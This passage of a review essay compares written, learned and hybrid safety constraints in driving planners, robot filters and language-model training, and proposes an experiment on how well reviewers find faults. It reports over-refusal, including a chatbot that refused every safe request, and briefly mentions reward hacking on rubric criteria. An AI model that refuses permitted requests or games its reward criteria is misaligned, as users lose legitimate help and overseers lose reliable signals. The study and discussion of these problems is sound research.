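The correction made the hand-designed map slightly worse. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the two costs reflect different preferences, so adding them disturbs the ranking of the paths. But the drop is only half a point, and the scores have no error ranges, so this is weak evidence against residual constraints in general. The table also lists the learned map's average as 89.07, but its scores for hard, medium and easy scenes average 88.83, which would put it just below the combination.

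The learned map did much better in hard scenes, where the car stayed on the road more often and made more progress. However, "hard" here means the original planner scored below 70. Almost any planner that chose different paths would tend to score higher than the original in those scenes and lower in the easy ones, which may explain part of the pattern.

Picking the better of the two maps for each scene would have raised the score to 91.78, but that requires already knowing the results. The higher score suggests that a good rule for switching between the maps might work better than adding them.

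The learned map has separate layers for moving obstacles, fixed obstacles, areas off the road and preferred lanes, so an outside reviewer could check whether a parked lorry appears in the right layer. But the layers may not represent what their names suggest. When Qiu and colleagues removed the part of the training that ties each layer to its label, the driving score changed only from 89.07 to 89.11, so a good score doesn't show that the "off-road" layer marks areas off the road.

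### Written checks on a learned planner

Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, use written rules to choose between complete plans. One planner is mostly learned and the other follows hand-written rules. At each step, the system does the following:

1. It rejects any plan that would cause an at-fault collision within two seconds if other road users kept their speed and direction.
2. It scores the remaining plans with a written formula and picks the best.
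3. If it has rejected both plans, it brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s².

Le Large and colleagues' driving system combines a learned planner with a shared written safety check. In simulated traffic, each of the system's planners caused 25 at-fault collisions by itself, and the combined system caused 16. They attribute the reduction to the shared check, which is stricter than the planners' own checks, which worked only below 5 m/s and braked about half as hard. The result shows what written checks can add to a learned system, but it doesn't test a residual constraint, because the learned part is a planner and not a safety score.

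An outsider could see which plan the system rejected and why, and could also check the scoring formula for faults. The formula multiplies several safety scores, so a zero in any of them rules a plan out. But a grazing collision scores close to 1, and a collision with a static obstacle never scores below 0.5. A plan that hits a static obstacle after three seconds could therefore outscore a safe plan if its other scores were more than twice as good.

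The car keeps replanning, so the two-second check should normally catch this later. At 20 metres per second, an obstacle two seconds away is 40 metres away, and the car needs only 25 metres to stop. A reader can find this gap and work out when it matters without running the system.

Other driving systems divide the work differently:

- In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a rule-based planner hands control to a learned policy when all of its own plans would cause a collision, leave the road or make no progress. An auditor would have to concentrate on these situations, because the written planner has no acceptable plan for them.
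- *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a written path planner with a learned estimate of future value, to help the car anticipate violations of three German motorway rules.
- *Learning to Explain While Planning* (2026) uses six written rule costs to train a neural planner, with a weight of 2.5 for collisions and 1.5 for reaching the goal. An auditor can read what the training penalised, but has to test whether the finished planner obeys the rules.

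### Learning the numbers in a safety formula

Yifru and Baheri (2024), in *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, start from a written template in signal temporal logic and learn its numbers. Their method works as follows:

1. Collect ten safe and ten unsafe runs.
2. Choose the numbers that best separate the safe runs from the unsafe ones.
3. Train a policy that incurs a cost of 1 whenever it violates the resulting formula, with a budget of zero.
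4. Have an expert label 50 of the policy's runs as safe or unsafe, add them to the collection and return to step 2. Stop when enough of the new runs are safe (90% in two tasks and 75% in the hardest).

Unlike ICL, this method learns from labelled unsafe runs, which can show that its formula missed a hazard, but only after the agent has acted unsafely.

The table compares the learned formulas with the true ones. Costs are averages per run, from three training runs.

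| Task | True rule | Learned rule | Cost with no rule | Cost with true rule | Cost with learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive in a circle | Stay between −1.20 and 1.00 | Stay between −0.93 and 1.06 | 390.3 | 1.4 | 8.4 |
| Reach goals | Avoid eight round hazards | Same, with centres misplaced by 0.03 to 0.60 | 48.8 | 4.9 | 24.3 |
| Run on two legs | Speed of 3.21 or less | Speed of 3.35 or less | 957.6 | 1.7 | 0.6 |

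The learned rules prevented most of the violations in two tasks and about half in the third. The runner's cost was lower with the learned limit, even though that limit is less strict. This could be chance, but Yifru and Baheri also calculated costs differently for each method, so the last column may count violations of the learned rule instead of the true one.

The learned speed limit classified every labelled run correctly, presumably because no run had a top speed between 3.21 and 3.35. In the task with eight hazards, the formula misclassified only about 5% of runs, but it placed one hazard's centre 0.6 from its true position. Each hazard has a radius of 0.4, so the formula misses more than 80% of that hazard's area. An outsider could find this error by comparing the coordinates in the formula with the hazard's measured position.

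The "expert" in these experiments was a program that applied the true formula, so the labels were always right. A person would have had to label between 300 and 850 runs per task, and would probably have made mistakes. Yifru and Baheri also acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee a safe policy.

Driving research gives some evidence that fitting a rule's parameters to data can work better than choosing them by hand. *A Framework for Learning Scoring Rules in Autonomous Driving Planning Systems* (2025) fits the parameters of logical driving rules to recordings of human drivers. In simulation, the fitted rules selected better plans than neural networks or expert-written rules did.

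The robot filter in *To Do or Not to Do* (2026) combines a minimum height for the robot's hand above the table, which people set, with a permitted range of distances from the target object, which comes from demonstrations. The filter rejects a position that violates either limit.

### Written propositions in a language model's reward

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI added written rules to this process (*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, 2024).

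They divided a safety policy into propositions that are either true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's request". The total reward for answer c to prompt p is

$$R_{\text{total}}(p,c)=R_{\text{model}}(p,c)+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

R_model is the learned reward model's score. Most of the φ_i are estimated probabilities that a proposition is true, and each w_i is a weight. Each type of response has about 20 such terms. A program running on a laptop takes a couple of minutes to fit the weights so that good answers outrank bad ones in a set of artificial examples.

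This is a reward, not a hard constraint, so a dangerous answer can still rank above a safe one if the reward model scores it highly enough. The fitting procedure is meant to prevent this, but it can't guarantee that answers unlike its examples will be ranked correctly.

The written part also depends on a learned judge, another language model that estimates how likely each proposition is to be true. On answers researchers had labelled by hand, the smallest judge was right 44% of the time and the largest 94%, so the same written propositions can produce very different rewards depending on the judge. If a verdict depends on five propositions and the errors are independent, even the largest judge gets all five right only about 72% of the time. An auditor therefore has to test the judge as well as read the propositions.

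Mu and colleagues compared three ways of training a chatbot. Researchers on the team rated the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

| Training | Answers without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Helpfulness data and human safety feedback | 100% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness data and rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

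Mu and colleagues combine the two columns into a single score, which is 97.1 for the rules and 91.7 for human feedback. But in an automated test on unsafe prompts from public conversations, human feedback prevented disallowed content in 99.8% of answers, compared with 96.0% for the rules. Whether the rules did better overall depends on how bad it is to refuse a safe request.

In this comparison, the learned reward model was trained only on helpfulness, so the safety came mostly from the rules. Mu and colleagues also added the rules to a reward model trained on human safety feedback, which is closer to a hybrid constraint. Refusals of safe requests fell by 16 percentage points, but the share of answers with disallowed content rose from 0.7% to 3.8%. (The headings for these two measures appear to be swapped in the detailed results, but the main text makes it clear which is which.)

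Mu and colleagues' experience with human feedback also shows how hard it can be to correct learned behaviour. Their first chatbot trained this way refused every safe request in the test, because only a third of the training examples for safe requests included a refusal with a low rating. They discovered this after training and had to add more refusals to the data by hand. They argue that such mistakes are generally quicker to fix with written rules, because a change to the judge's instructions applies immediately to all the data. This is plausible, but they didn't time any repairs.

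OpenAI released the code and the instructions for the judge, so outsiders can read every proposition and look for missing ones. The judge was an in-house model, and a different judge might give different verdicts.

Later researchers have used longer checklists, usually called rubrics. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) applies them to other kinds of tasks and presents them as a transparent alternative to learning from preferences. *RUBAS* (2026) uses them to teach safe behavior to language models that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a weighted sum like the one above and discusses reward hacking, where a model learns to exploit weaknesses in the criteria.

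The total can also hide which criteria an answer failed. Shahriari, Som and Song (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that different patterns of verdicts can earn the same reward. Suppose a rubric gives 2 points for avoiding dangerous instructions and 1 point each for being polite and complete. A dangerous answer that is polite and complete then scores the same as a safe one that is rude and incomplete, so an auditor needs the individual verdicts. Shahriari and colleagues use a statistical model to estimate an answer's quality from the whole pattern. This improved training, but a reader can no longer work out the reward by adding up points.

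### Safety learned only from preferences

Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, use no written safety rules. They assume that people who compare recorded runs want different things but all dislike the same dangers. Their algorithm first learns a set of skills, each of which suits some of these people. For a new task, it uses only the task reward to train a policy that chooses among the skills. If every skill avoids the shared dangers, a policy made up of those skills should too.

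On six simulated robot tasks, this method reduced the average safety cost to 2–3% of that of an agent trained on the task reward alone. The new agents still earned over 90% as much reward as an agent given the true safety cost, counting random behaviour as zero. A simpler method, which adds a reward learned from the preferences to the task reward, did worse on average and was sensitive to how the two rewards were weighted. It also did much worse when one group supplied ten times as much data as the others, because the learned reward also reflected that group's goals, not only the shared concern for safety.

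Lin and Brown also ran a small test in which an agent chose between two answers to a question. It never chose a harmful answer, while an agent trained only on the task reward had an average safety cost of 0.24. But the first agent's task reward was lower, at 0.75 compared with 0.95.

Their theory requires everyone to care about safety far more than about their own goals. If a run has 100 steps and each step can add or subtract up to 1 point for a person's own goals, the penalty for an unsafe step has to exceed 200. Someone who would accept a near miss to save a minute doesn't fit this assumption. The preferences in the experiments also came from a program that knew the true rewards. In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025), real people judged clips of simulated driving. They labelled the clips as safe or unsafe and separately chose which did the task better,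 so an auditor could review the safety labels apart from the task preferences.

Lin and Brown's method gives an auditor no text to read and no separate safety score to query. Mistakes in the preferences may also be hard to notice. When Lin and Brown reversed some of the preferences at random, safety got worse but task performance hardly changed, so monitoring task performance alone would not have revealed the problem.

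### The missing experiment

Researchers tested these systems by measuring collisions, violations, refusals and rewards. None measured how well reviewers could find faults or how long it took to correct one. Qiu and colleagues call their cost maps inspectable, and Yifru and Baheri call temporal logic human-interpretable, but neither team asked reviewers to find a mistake.

An experiment could test this on a task with known hazards, such as Yifru and Baheri's:

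1. Build a written constraint, a neural constraint and a hybrid for the same task. Adjust them until agents trained under each have similar rewards and violation rates.
2. Make copies with one deliberate fault each, such as a missing hazard, a safe area marked as forbidden or a slightly lax threshold. Leave some copies unchanged.
3. Give professional reviewers randomly chosen copies and a fixed amount of time. Let them use the normal tools for each kind of constraint, including solvers for formulas and plots for networks.
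4. Record which faults they find, how often they report faults that aren't there, and how confident they are.
5. Ask engineers to repair a known fault. Record how long this takes and how many other verdicts change.

The unchanged copies are important, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. If reviewers found 70% of the faults in written constraints and 50% of those in neural ones, and each reviewer judged one faulty copy, the study would need about 90 reviewers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Fewer reviewers would be enough if each judged several copies, though one person's judgements aren't independent of each other.

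The researchers could also give reviewers the records of a simulated accident and ask which part of the constraint was responsible. This might be hardest for the hybrid, since the fault could be in either part or in how they combine. Reviewers might also stop after finding nothing wrong in the written part of a hybrid, so the researchers should put some of the deliberate faults in the network alone.
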